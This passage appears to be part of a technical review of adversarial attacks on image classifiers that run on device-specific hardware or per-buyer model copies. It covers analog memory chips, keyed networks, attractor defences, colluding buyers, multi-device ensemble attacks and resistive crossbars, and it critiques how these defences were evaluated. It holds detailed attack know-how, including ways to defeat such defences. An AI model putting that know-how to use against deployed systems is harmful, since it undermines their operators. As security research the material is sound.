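Some of the high figures in the read-out column may be weak evidence of robustness. An untargeted minimum-distortion attack does not need to change an image that its model already misclassifies. In the first DenseNet-40 row, the read-out weights misclassified 80% of ordinary images. If the attack was untargeted, most of its "adversarial" images may have been unaltered images, which the victim would usually classify correctly.

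This cannot explain the trend on VGG-8, because the attack's success rate still rises when only the images it had to change are counted. That rate, roughly estimated by dividing the victim's lost accuracy by the share of images that the read-out weights classified correctly, rises from about 8% with the largest offsets to 44% with the smallest. DenseNet-40 might follow the same trend with better ADCs, since even with the smallest offsets its read-out weights were only about as accurate as those in the second VGG-8 row.

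How the attacker gets the weights also matters. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a thief could probe the output of the ADC that the chip uses to check its memory cells during programming. Anyone able to do that has physical access to the victim chip and could probably measure its offsets too. *Compute-in-Memory Implementation of State Space Models for Event Sequence Processing* (2025) describes such a measurement as routine calibration, in which fitting a straight line between each ADC's raw and ideal outputs gives its offset and gain.

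A computer calculates the chip's weights during fine-tuning, so an attacker without the chip might instead obtain a leaked file of them. The attacker could then search for the offsets that make the stolen weights accurate again, though nobody has reported trying this. There would be far fewer unknown offsets than weights, because a SAR ADC has only one comparator.

### Why a second chip helped with only one network

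If two chips start from the same network and change independently by equal amounts, the distance between them is about 1.4 times the distance from either chip to the original. The original model should therefore be a better surrogate than a second chip. The DenseNet-40 results fit this, since the victim was 1 to 3 points more accurate under the second-chip attack than under the attack on the original model.

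On VGG-8, the second chip was better for the attacker than the original model by 9 to 12 points, so the two chips must have shared something that the original model lacked. Both round their sums with the same type of ADC, and both had extra training on the same images. The 2-bit weights may also contribute. Each has at most four possible values, so a small update either leaves it unchanged or moves it a full step, and fine-tuning may have moved many of the same weights on both chips.

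Huang and colleagues do not explain this difference between the two networks, and their data cannot isolate the cause because the networks differ in both architecture and weight precision. Errors that build up over DenseNet-40's many layers could hide what its chips have in common. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because DenseNet-40 with the smallest offsets and VGG-8 with the second-largest depended on their offsets to a similar degree, yet the second chip helped only on VGG-8. Testing VGG-8 with 8-bit weights would show how much the precision matters.

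The second-chip attack's advantage also depends on how the attack measures the size of a change. In a separate test on VGG-8 with the $L_2$ norm, the second-chip attack reduced the victim's accuracy to 63%, compared with 74% for the attack on the original model. With the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms, the gap was 2 or 3 points. The victim was slightly more accurate before any attack in the second-chip tests, so these gaps probably slightly understate the attack's advantage.

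### How much of the protection comes from the offsets

Under the second-chip attack, the victim's accuracy stayed between 62% and 65% on VGG-8 and between 85% and 87% on DenseNet-40, whatever the size of the offsets. If different offsets were what stopped the adversarial examples, smaller offsets should have let more of them through.

The last VGG-8 row suggests another cause. The copy in that row uses the victim's own read-out weights, and leaving out the offsets and the ADC's rounding lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. Yet the victim classified 51% of the adversarial images correctly, while the copy got almost none right. Images whose classification changes with such a small difference must lie very close to the boundary between two classes, as Carlini-Wagner examples do unless the attacker sets a large confidence margin. Huang and colleagues used only versions of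 Carlini-Wagner and do not report the margin.

Two tests would separate the effect of the offsets from that of the weak adversarial examples. One is to fine-tune two copies of the network without offsets and measure how well adversarial examples transfer between them. If the victim still kept about 64% accuracy on VGG-8, the offsets would be contributing very little. The other is to repeat the second-chip attack with PGD or a larger margin.

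The attacker also used only one chip at a time. Huang and colleagues did not test a stronger attacker, who could fine-tune copies of the network to many simulated offset patterns and attack all the copies at once, as in the attack on undervolted chips.

They also did not test an attacker who holds the victim chip, but two results suggest that such an attacker would succeed. An attack run on the second chip, which had the same defence as the victim, reduced that chip's accuracy to 0%. In other simulations, Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, gave the attacker a map of the victim's faulty memory cells, and the attack succeeded almost every time, even against adversarially trained networks.

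### Measurements on fabricated chips

All the offsets in these experiments came from circuit simulations of a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, not from measurements of finished chips. Real ADCs do vary enough to affect accuracy. In *High-Throughput In-Memory Computing for Binary Deep Neural Networks with Monolithically Integrated RRAM*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured a chip with eight flash ADCs. When all eight used the same reference levels, their outputs varied widely. Giving each ADC its own levels removed most of the variation and noticeably improved accuracy. They add that standard offset-cancelling circuits would make separate levels unnecessary.

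The defence therefore relies on a flaw that manufacturers have good reason to fix. Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning*, simulated several networks using measurements from 80 ADCs on a 40-nanometre test chip. Tuning the reference levels for groups of eight ADCs was enough for VGG-8, which reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% without hardware errors. A much larger ImageNet network failed with this shared tuning, but came within a percentage point of its error-free accuracy when each ADC was tuned separately. Chips tuned this way would have few differences left for the defence's fine-tuning to use.

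Fine-tuning to a real analog chip also works. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) describes programming a network onto a chip one layer at a time. After each layer, the researchers ran training images through the chip and used the measured outputs to adjust the remaining layers in software. The finished networks were about as accurate as software versions with 4-bit weights. The work was aimed at accuracy and did not involve adversarial examples.

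More recent work on chip-specific networks has focused on preventing copying. In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) measured commercial flash memory and used the data to model a network with one layer of fixed, chip-specific random values. Accuracy fell sharply when they moved the trained weights to another chip. This makes a stolen network less useful, but it does not show that adversarial examples fail to transfer between chips, because an attacker with a second chip would use weights trained for it.

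Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) attacked a fabricated analog chip in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. They write that adversarial examples built on such hardware are specific to one chip, but their main experiments do not include a second chip. Nobody appears to have measured how well adversarial examples transfer between two real analog chips, each fine-tuned to its own errors.

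## Different copies for different users, and attackers who hold several

Manufacturers can use software to make each copy of a network different, rather than relying on physical flaws in the devices. This costs little and works on ordinary chips. Researchers can also make as many of these copies as they like, so they can measure what an attacker gains from holding several.

### Keys built into the network

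*Sitatapatra* is designed for a firm that sells similar security cameras to banks and to homes. If both run the same network, an attacker can buy a home camera, build an adversarial example on it and use that example against the camera in a bank vault. The system therefore gives each network its own key, which affects the network in two ways.

The first is a detector, which applies a polynomial to the outputs of each layer and checks the results against a threshold. One of the keys is the rule $2x^2+3x+5<6$. An output of 0.2 gives 5.68, which satisfies the rule, but 0.4 gives 6.52, which breaks it. Training penalises violations on ordinary images, so a violation after training suggests that the image is adversarial. The second is a guard, which rescales each of a layer's feature maps using random constants derived from the key. Networks with different keys therefore learn different weights.

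There are fewer distinct keys than the choice of coefficients suggests. The rule above applies to layers that never output negative numbers, so it only requires each output to stay below about 0.28. A second key, $2x^2+4x+5<6$, requires each output to stay below about 0.22. Adversarial examples built on the network with the second key lowered the first network's accuracy almost as much as they lowered the second's.

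Even very different keys gave limited protection. The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the victim network classified about 94% of ordinary images correctly. Without keys, the attacker's network and the victim network differed only in their starting weights.

| Attack | Victim accuracy, no keys | Victim accuracy, different keys | Flagged, different keys | Mean $L_\infty$ change, different keys |
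|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| PGD, 50 steps | not reported | 60.9% | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 10.4% | 15.7% | 98.6% | 0.38 |

The detector caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner examples, but these changed some pixels by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. PGD changed pixels far less, yet made the victim misclassify about a third of the images and raised almost no alarms. The reported detection rate of over 95% for this network therefore applies only to Carlini-Wagner. An attacker who knows the design could also try to keep the layer outputs low, but none of these attacks did.

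Adversarial images can reveal which device the attacker used. In one experiment with four keys, a simple classifier correctly identified the key an image came from for 72% of FGSM images and 40% of images from a mixture of attacks. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Giving every cheap device its own key is impractical, so *Sitatapatra* suggests dividing mass-market products into several dozen families, each with its own key. With 30 families, a device bought at random would have about a 1 in 30 chance of sharing the victim's key. But a patient attacker could collect devices from most of the families and look for an image that fools them all.

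### A rewritten copy for each buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, give each buyer a different copy of the model. The attacker is a buyer who wants to fool another buyer's copy. They can query their own copy about a million times but see only its labels, and they get only one or a few attempts on the victim's copy. Among the examples that fool the attacker's copy, the replication rate is the share that also fool the victim's.

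The seller could train each copy from scratch with a new random seed, but this took over an hour per copy. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the original network $M$ and add a second set of scores $R_i$, which differs for each buyer $i$:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x)+R_i(x)}{\|M(x)+R_i(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator only rescales the scores to add up to 1. One version of $R_i$, a permutation, shuffles the original scores among the classes in a secret order and multiplies them by a constant $\alpha$, which was 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

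For example, suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until $M$ gives 0.8 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The attacker's copy adds 0.8 times the "cat" score to "dog", for a total of 0.84, and 0.8 times the "truck" score to "cat", which stays at 0.80. It therefore outputs "dog". The victim's copy instead adds 0.8 times the "cat" score to "truck" and 0.8 times the "dog" score to "cat". The totals are 0.96 for "cat", 0.64 for "truck" and 0.20 for "dog", so the attack fails.

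The attacker could keep going until $M$ gives 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". "Dog" then wins on the victim's copy too, by 0.90 to 0.82. In fact, no shuffle can stop an example that $M$ misclassifies with enough confidence. If $M$ gives a class probability $p$, that class keeps a total of at least $p$. A rival can have at most $1-p$ of its own plus $\alpha p$ from the shuffle, so the first class wins on every copy whenever

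$$p > 1-p+\alpha p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\alpha} \approx 0.83$$

This is why the copies remain accurate on ordinary images, which $M$ usually classifies with high confidence. It also means that an adversarial example that $M$ misclassifies with high confidence works on every copy.

The other version of $R_i$ uses attractors, which are based on a method from digital watermarking. The copy compares the image with secret patterns and adjusts the class scores to reflect the result. This adds steep bumps and holes to the scores, which an attack tends to follow. Another copy has its bumps in different places, so the change the attack made to the image is useless against it. A simple variant, spread spectrum, measures how well the image matches each pattern. A stronger variant, quantization index modulation (QIM), measures how far the match is from the nearest point on a regular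 grid, which spreads bumps over the whole input space.

The replication rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 96.3% |
| Permutation | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 94.0% |
| Attractors, spread spectrum | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Attractors, QIM | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 94.5% |
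| Separate training and QIM | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% | not reported |

QIM performed best and cost very little. Each copy needed only 2 kilobytes of extra storage and 0.4 milliseconds more per image.

However, all three attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label, so the low rates are weak evidence for the defence. Separate training is not a defence, and PGD examples usually transfer between networks trained that way, yet it kept the rates for two of the attacks below 6%. Zhang and colleagues report no tests with PGD or with large confidence margins.

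They do report that the gradients of two QIM copies are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity near 0. But gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of an image, where the bumps dominate. An attacker could instead train a smooth surrogate on the labels from their own copy. Because the bumps hardly affect the labels of ordinary images, the surrogate would imitate $M$, and a high-confidence adversarial example built on it might work on every copy.

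### Buyers who pool their copies

Attackers can also get past the bumps by combining several copies, which Zhang and colleagues call collusion. Their attack assumes that the colluders have recovered the parameters of their copies. It averages the copies' outputs, runs DeepFool on the average, and keeps only the examples that fool every copy in the group. Ignoring the rescaling, the average of $n$ copies that share one original network is

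$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(M(x)+R_i(x)\right) = M(x)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i(x)$$

As $n$ grows, the first term stays the same, while the differences between buyers increasingly cancel in the second. In the experiments, each copy also had its own training run, which made the attack harder, but the success rate still rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, measured how much of the change in the correct class's score came from the original network and how much from the attractors in each successful attack. In most attacks on a single copy, the attractors contributed more than the original network, but their contribution was visibly smaller when the attacker used eight copies together.

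To solve this, they vary the strength of the attractors with the gap between the original network's two highest class probabilities. The attractors are strong when the gap is very small or very large, and almost absent in between. The surface therefore keeps changing as an attack moves an image step by step, and the attack may go in circles. With this defence, the success rate of the DeepFool collusion attack levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies.

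The levelling off may reflect a failing attack. Averaging 40 copies should bring the colluders closer to what the copies have in common, so a well-designed attack ought to keep improving. The attacks also did much worse on the attacker's own copy, where HopSkipJump's success, for example, fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. Part of that fall may come from a limit of 1.0 on the $L_2$ change, because the 97.5% is the same figure as in the 2021 tests, where no limit is mentioned. But *Adaptive Attractors* says the defence is meant to prevent convergence, which is a form of obfuscated gradients.

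The design also guarantees that some attacks work. When the gap is large, the defence sets the attractors slightly too weak to change the original network's label, so every copy misclassifies any image that the original confidently misclassifies. An attacker with a good imitation of the original network might not need to collude.

A second collusion test used a version of the boundary attack that requires the image to fool every colluding copy at each step. As copies were added, the success rate rose more slowly than it had against fixed attractors, but the attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10, too few to tell whether the rate was levelling off.

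### One image for many devices

The general form of the collusion attack applies to chips as well as software copies. The attacker wants an image that fools a device they have never seen, so they maximise the average loss over the devices they have:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f_i(x+\delta),y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[L(f_d(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

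Here $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the sampled devices, and the expectation on the right is over all devices $d$ of that design. The attack works like EOT but averages over devices instead of runs. If the devices are also noisy from run to run, the attacker averages over both.

The finished image needs testing on a device that wasn't used to build it. Its loss on the attacker's own devices overstates how well it will work on others, just as a network's accuracy on its training images overstates its accuracy on new ones. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalise this comparison in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They define the transferability error as the difference in expected loss, over all models, between the best possible image within the budget and the image the attacker found. They prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap between the average loss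 over the attacker's models and the average over all models. Using more models, and more varied ones, helps to narrow that gap.

### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how much each extra device is worth. Suppose a device gives the correct class the score $\sum_j v_j x_j$, and the image is misclassified if the score falls far enough. Each weight has the form

$$v_j = w_j + e_j$$

where $w_j$ is shared by all devices and $e_j$ is the device's own error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let every $w_j$ equal $\sigma$, so that a typical error is as large as the shared weight.

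Demontis and colleagues show that, for small changes, the victim's loss rises by the inner product of the change and the victim's gradient. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the change that most raises the surrogate's loss is then a single FGSM step. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $v$, so an attacker lowers the score by changing each $x_j$ by $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_j)$.

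On the attacker's own device, every coordinate then lowers the score by $\varepsilon|v_j|$. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable and $\Phi(a)$ the probability that $Z$ is below $a$. The average drop per coordinate, in units of $\varepsilon\sigma$, is

$$\mathbb{E}|1+Z| = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-1/2} + 2\Phi(1)-1 \approx 0.48+0.68 \approx 1.17$$

An unseen device has weights $v'_j=w_j+e'_j$, whose errors have nothing to do with the attack. Its average drop per coordinate, in the same units, is

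$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sgn}(v_j)\,v'_j]}{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sgn}(v_j)] = \Phi(1)-\Phi(-1) \approx 0.84-0.16 = 0.68$$

The attacker's device gives the correct sign of the shared weight for 84% of the coordinates. For the other 16%, the attack tends to raise the victim's score.

If the attacker averages four devices, the errors partly cancel and their standard deviation halves to $\sigma/2$. The sign is now right for 97.7% of coordinates, and the unseen device's score drops by $2\Phi(2)-1\approx0.95$. For $n$ devices the formula is $2\Phi(\sqrt{n})-1$, which approaches 1.00:

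| Attack fitted to | Average drop on the attacker's devices | Average drop on an unseen device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 device | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| 2 devices | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 4 devices | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 9 devices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared weights $w$ alone | no device | 1.00 |

An attack built using one device overfits to that device's errors and loses about 40% of its effect on another device. Each device the attacker adds makes the attack slightly less effective on the attacker's own hardware but more effective on all other devices.

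An attacker who knows only the shared weights does better than one who owns a single device (1.00 versus 0.68), because no single device's errors skew the attack. The DenseNet-40 results on analog memory fit this pattern. Only an attacker who knows the victim's own errors can reach 1.17.

These differences can determine whether an attack works. Suppose an image has 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, and the score must drop by 0.8 per coordinate to change the label. With so many coordinates, the drop on each unseen device stays within a few hundredths of the average. The one-device attack would then fool its own device but almost no others, while the four-device attack would fool nearly all of them. Anyone who tested only the one-device attack would conclude that the defence works almost perfectly. With a 30% larger budget, the one-device attack would also succeed on unseen devices, because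 its drop would rise to 0.89.

### Where real devices differ from the example

The figures depend on how large the errors are compared with the shared weights. If each $w_j$ were a tenth of $\sigma$, an attack fitted to one device would achieve 8% of the drop that the shared weights allow, and reaching 68% would take 100 devices. Even an attacker who knew the shared weights exactly would cause a drop of only 0.10, compared with 0.80 for one who knew the victim's errors. Large enough differences between devices could therefore give real protection, at least within a fixed budget.

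Separate fine-tuning changes the example in two ways. First, the errors are no longer independent, because each device adjusts its weights to its own faults. Averaging only the weights would leave out the faults, which also determine how each device behaves. Second, the shared part, $w$, may no longer be the original network. If fine-tuning moves the weights of all devices in the same direction, as it may have done for VGG-8 on the analog chips, that common change becomes part of $w$, and an attacker can learn it from a second device but not from the original network.

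In deep networks, gradients also change as the image changes, so the average of several networks does not behave like one network with averaged weights. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) built surrogates by adding random normal noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-50. This would not help in the linear example, where the noise would average out and leave $w$. On ImageNet, however, it raised the success rate against a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 60.6%. The noise helped only when its size was within a narrow range.

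Gubri and colleagues had much more success with weights collected during a few extra rounds of training at a high learning rate, which reached 95.4%. They attribute this partly to adversarial examples that tolerate small differences between the surrogate and the victim. An attacker who knows only the shared network may therefore benefit from simulating variations of it, especially ones that training could produce.

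Deep networks may also need more surrogates than the linear example, in which four devices already achieve 95% of the maximum. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ensembles of up to 64 image classifiers and tested the resulting images on other models. The attacks had to produce a chosen wrong class within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

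With many surrogates, a standard attack that averaged their gradients could also stall, because gradients pointing in different directions cancelled out. Methods that favour directions shared by the models avoided this. Liu and colleagues used surrogates with many different architectures. When devices run versions of one network, the gradients probably conflict less, unless a defence such as attractors deliberately makes them conflict.

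### When the seller publishes a close relative

Companies often release a small version of a large model for use on phones, so an attacker may get something close to the shared model without buying several devices. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) study how the small model helps an attacker fool the large one on the company's server. They assume that the attacker can extract the small model from a device and compute its gradients.

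They tried two kinds of attack within a budget of 8/255. The first transfers PGD examples from the small model to the server. They measured it by the relative fooling rate, which is the server model's loss of accuracy divided by its loss under a direct white-box attack. The second queries the server for class probabilities to estimate its gradient, using the small model's gradient as a guide, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. For a ResNet-50 server model on CIFAR-10, the results were:

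| What the attacker has | Relative fooling rate, PGD | Mean queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | none | 3,047 | 28% |
| Published SqueezeNet | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |
| Attacker's own ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| Published version with about half the weights removed | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| Published 8-bit version | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |

A compressed copy of the server model was about as useful to an attacker as the server model itself. SqueezeNet, which has a different architecture, was less useful than a model the attacker could train, so publishing it would add little risk from an attacker with suitable training data.

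Hong and colleagues also tested two commercial services. On Amazon SageMaker Edge, the on-device models were functionally identical to the server models, and both kinds of attack succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries. On Google's AutoML, the published model was little or no help. The researchers could only approximate that model's gradients, and the server accepted only whole-number pixel values, so rounding may have erased some of their changes to the images.

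Their proposed defence, similarity unpairing, fine-tunes the small model before release. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients of the two models point in similar directions:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\cdot\cos\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{small}},\nabla_x L_{\text{server}}\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off. This would not work for linear classifiers, because two that give the same scores for all images must have the same weights. Deep networks can agree on the labels of ordinary images and still have very different gradients. The results depended strongly on the type of model and the dataset:

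| Released model | Relative fooling rate, PGD | Mean queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.09 | 29 → 3,412 | 100% → 15% |
| 8-bit, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% |
| 8-bit, ImageNet | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% |

The full-size model was only a test case, since it would be too large for most devices. The 15% attack success rate against it overstates the protection. An attacker with no published model succeeded 28% of the time, so the altered model misled the attacker, and one who noticed this could ignore that model. For the 8-bit ImageNet model, the defence made the attacker use more queries but stopped very few attacks.

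An attacker who knows about unpairing might also partly reverse it. They could fine-tune the released model again without the penalty, or use its labels to train a new network whose gradients might be closer to the server's. Hong and colleagues leave open whether stronger attacks would weaken the defence, and what happens when a company releases several slightly different versions over time. An attacker could collect those versions and attack their average, as colluding buyers do with their copies.

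## Simulated resistive crossbars with matched, mismatched and mapped hardware

An attacker targeting an analog chip may not know its hardware type and may build the attack on the wrong one. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) simulated attackers who ignore the hardware, model it correctly or mistake it for another type. Lv and colleagues simulated an attacker who maps the victim device's faults. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether analog errors help the defender.

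### How a crossbar multiplies

A resistive crossbar is one form of the memory grid in a compute-in-memory chip, with a cell wherever a horizontal wire crosses a vertical one. In resistive random access memory (RRAM), each cell stores a number as a conductance, the inverse of its resistance. To multiply a matrix by a vector, the chip applies a voltage to each row. By Ohm's law, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ then passes a current equal to the voltage $V_i$ times the conductance $G_{ij}$. The currents in a column add up to

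$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

For example, 0.2 volts across a cell of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across a cell of 20 microsiemens give 2 microamps each, so the column carries 4 microamps. All columns work at once, which makes the operation fast and efficient. Because a cell has only a few distinct conductance levels, the chip splits each weight into slices of a few bits and stores them separately.

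The wires and the circuits around the grid also have resistance. They use up part of the voltage, so less current flows than the formula predicts. To see what affects the loss, suppose that all $n$ cells in a column have resistance $R$ and receive the same voltage, and that one resistance $r$ at the end of the column stands for all the unwanted ones. The cells have a combined resistance of $R/n$, and the column loses a fraction

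$$\frac{r}{r + R/n}$$

of its current. Taller columns therefore lose more, and cells with higher resistance lose less. Roy and colleagues simulated three types of crossbar that differ in these two respects. They measured the error with the non-ideality factor, which is the average shortfall of the output as a fraction of the ideal output. The last column of the table applies the simplified formula with $r$ set to 500 ohms for illustration:

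| Crossbar | Grid | Lowest cell resistance | Non-ideality factor | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-error | 64 × 64 | 300,000 ohms | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Medium-error | 32 × 32 | 100,000 ohms | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| High-error | 64 × 64 | 100,000 ohms | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A column that stores large weights loses a bigger share of its output than one that stores small weights, and the conductance of a cell changes with the voltage across it. The error in each output therefore depends on all the inputs and weights in the grid. Multiplying every output by 1.35 would correct the errors only if every output were exactly 26% too low.

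Roy and colleagues trained a small neural network on detailed circuit simulations to predict these outputs, and used its predictions in place of exact multiplication. For a given crossbar type, the predictor always returns the same output for the same inputs and weights, so the experiments compare types of hardware, not individual chips. As with approximate multipliers, an attacker who buys the same product as the victim gets a perfect match. A mismatched attacker is like someone who buys a rival manufacturer's product. Roy and colleagues suggest that variation between chips might make attacks transfer less well, but they did not simulate this variation.

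### Attackers who ignore the hardware

The attackers in the first set of experiments assumed that the network ran on exact digital hardware. The white-box attacker had the weights and ran 30 steps of PGD. Another attacker queried a digital copy, trained three surrogates on its raw scores and attacked all three together. The last used Square Attack, a query-based method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10:

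| Attack | Budget | Digital | Low-error | Medium-error | High-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% |
| White-box PGD | 1/255 | 19.64% | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% |
| White-box PGD | 2/255 | 0.51% | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% |
| PGD on surrogates | 4/255 | 18.91% | 17.15% | 26.60% | 30.35% |
| Square Attack | 4/255 | 9.29% | 36.47% | 73.79% | 71.18% |

The high-error crossbar raised accuracy under white-box PGD by 35 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The gain was less than half as large at 2/255, and the crossbars did not help at larger budgets. On ImageNet, the best result at 1/255 was only 10.3%.

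The crossbars appear to do best against Square Attack, but this attack stops as soon as the digital copy gives a wrong label, so its examples have small margins and transfer poorly, like those of minimum-distortion attacks.

Roy and colleagues compared the crossbars with software defences that the attacker also ignored. Rounding input pixels to 4 bits gave 55.29% accuracy under white-box PGD at 1/255, about the same as the high-error crossbar. Stochastic activation pruning gave 64.26%, although Athalye and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0% using an adaptive attack with a larger budget.

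### Running the attack through the crossbar

In Roy and colleagues' study, the adaptive white-box attacker has the network's weights and a crossbar. Crossbars built for running networks cannot compute gradients, so the attacker runs the image forward through the crossbar, errors included, and records the output of every layer. An ordinary computer then uses these outputs to compute the gradients, working backwards through the layers as if each multiplication had been exact.

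This is a form of BPDA. Let $a$ be the input to a layer, $W$ its weights and $e(a)$ the error that the crossbar adds, so that the layer's output is

$$z = Wa + e(a)$$

If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the exact gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the attacker's approximation to it, are

$$\nabla_a L = \left(W + J_e(a)\right)^{\top}\delta \;\approx\; W^{\top}\delta$$

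where $J_e(a)$ describes how the error changes when the input changes. The attacker drops this term but keeps the effect of the error on $\delta$, because $\delta$ comes from the recorded outputs. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's input should be 0.1 but the crossbar's errors lower it to −0.05. These networks set negative values to zero, so the neuron is switched off on the victim's hardware. An attacker who assumes exact arithmetic would waste effort trying to change the image through that neuron, while the hardware-in-the-loop attacker knows that it has no effect.

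When the attacker's crossbar matched the victim's, accuracy on the high-error crossbar fell from 54.98% to 28.84% at 1/255 and from 17.22% to 1.87% at 2/255. On ImageNet it fell from 10.30% to 0.80% at 1/255.

The 28.84% accuracy is 9 points above the digital network's accuracy under its own white-box attack. Roy and colleagues interpret this gap as robustness that remains against an attacker with full knowledge of the hardware. The gap may also reflect the missing term in the gradient, or too few attack steps. They write that no simple differentiable function describes the crossbar's errors, but their simulator predicts those errors with a two-layer neural network, which is differentiable. An attacker could compute gradients through that network and use BPDA only for the rounding steps around it. Roy and colleagues did not report such an attack.

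Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, simulated crossbars with unwanted resistances and a random 10% variation in the cells. PGD examples built on the simulated crossbar did less damage to it than examples built on the exact network, by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. This is a clearer sign of a failing attack, and one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Bhattacharjee and Panda themselves attribute the robustness to obfuscated gradients.

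Their measure of robustness, adversarial loss, also favours inaccurate hardware. It is accuracy without an attack minus accuracy under attack. If an attack lowers one network's accuracy from 90% to 5% and another's from 75% to 5%, the second has an adversarial loss 15 points smaller, although both are equally accurate under attack. The crossbars lowered accuracy on clean inputs, so part of the reported gain of 10 to 20 points may come from that drop.

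### Attacking with the wrong crossbar

Roy and colleagues also used the adversarial images built on the high-error crossbar against the other two types. The table compares their effect with that of the attack that ignores the hardware:

| Victim crossbar | Hardware ignored, 1/255 | Built on high-error crossbar, 1/255 | Hardware ignored, 2/255 | Built on high-error crossbar, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
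| Low-error | 17.56% | 43.45% | 0.45% | 6.98% |
| Medium-error | 46.12% | 31.78% | 8.51% | 2.13% |
| High-error (match) | 54.98% | 28.84% | 17.22% | 1.87% |

Ignoring the hardware would have made the attack much more effective against the low-error crossbar. The paper's text gives the victim's accuracy under the hardware-blind attack as 0.60%, but its results table gives 17.56%. The 0.60% is the ImageNet figure for the same crossbar and budget, so it was probably copied by mistake. It makes the difference look larger, but the conclusion holds with either number.

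Against the medium-error crossbar, however, attacks that used the wrong hardware model worked better than attacks that used none. The non-ideality factors help to explain this. The low-error crossbar (0.07) is much closer to exact arithmetic (0) than to the high-error crossbar (0.26), while the medium-error one (0.14) is about equally far from both. A hardware model therefore helps the attacker only if it is at least about as close to the victim's hardware as exact arithmetic is. An attacker who does not know the victim's crossbar type could average gradients from several simulated crossbars and exact arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues tested only one model at a time.

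Surrogates trained on queries transferred much better between crossbar types. When the attacker trained the three surrogates on raw scores from the high-error crossbar, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 fell to 1.27% on that crossbar, 1.45% on the medium-error one and 1.95% on the low-error one. Surrogates trained on the digital copy's scores left accuracy between 17% and 30%.

The surrogate and white-box results differ partly because the attacks had different budgets. The surrogate attack could change each pixel four times as much as the white-box attack that transferred badly. With a budget of 2/255, even the mismatched white-box attack fooled the low-error crossbar on 93% of images. Surrogates also learn from scores over many images, so they may capture what the different crossbar types have in common and miss finer details that mislead a white-box attack on the wrong hardware.

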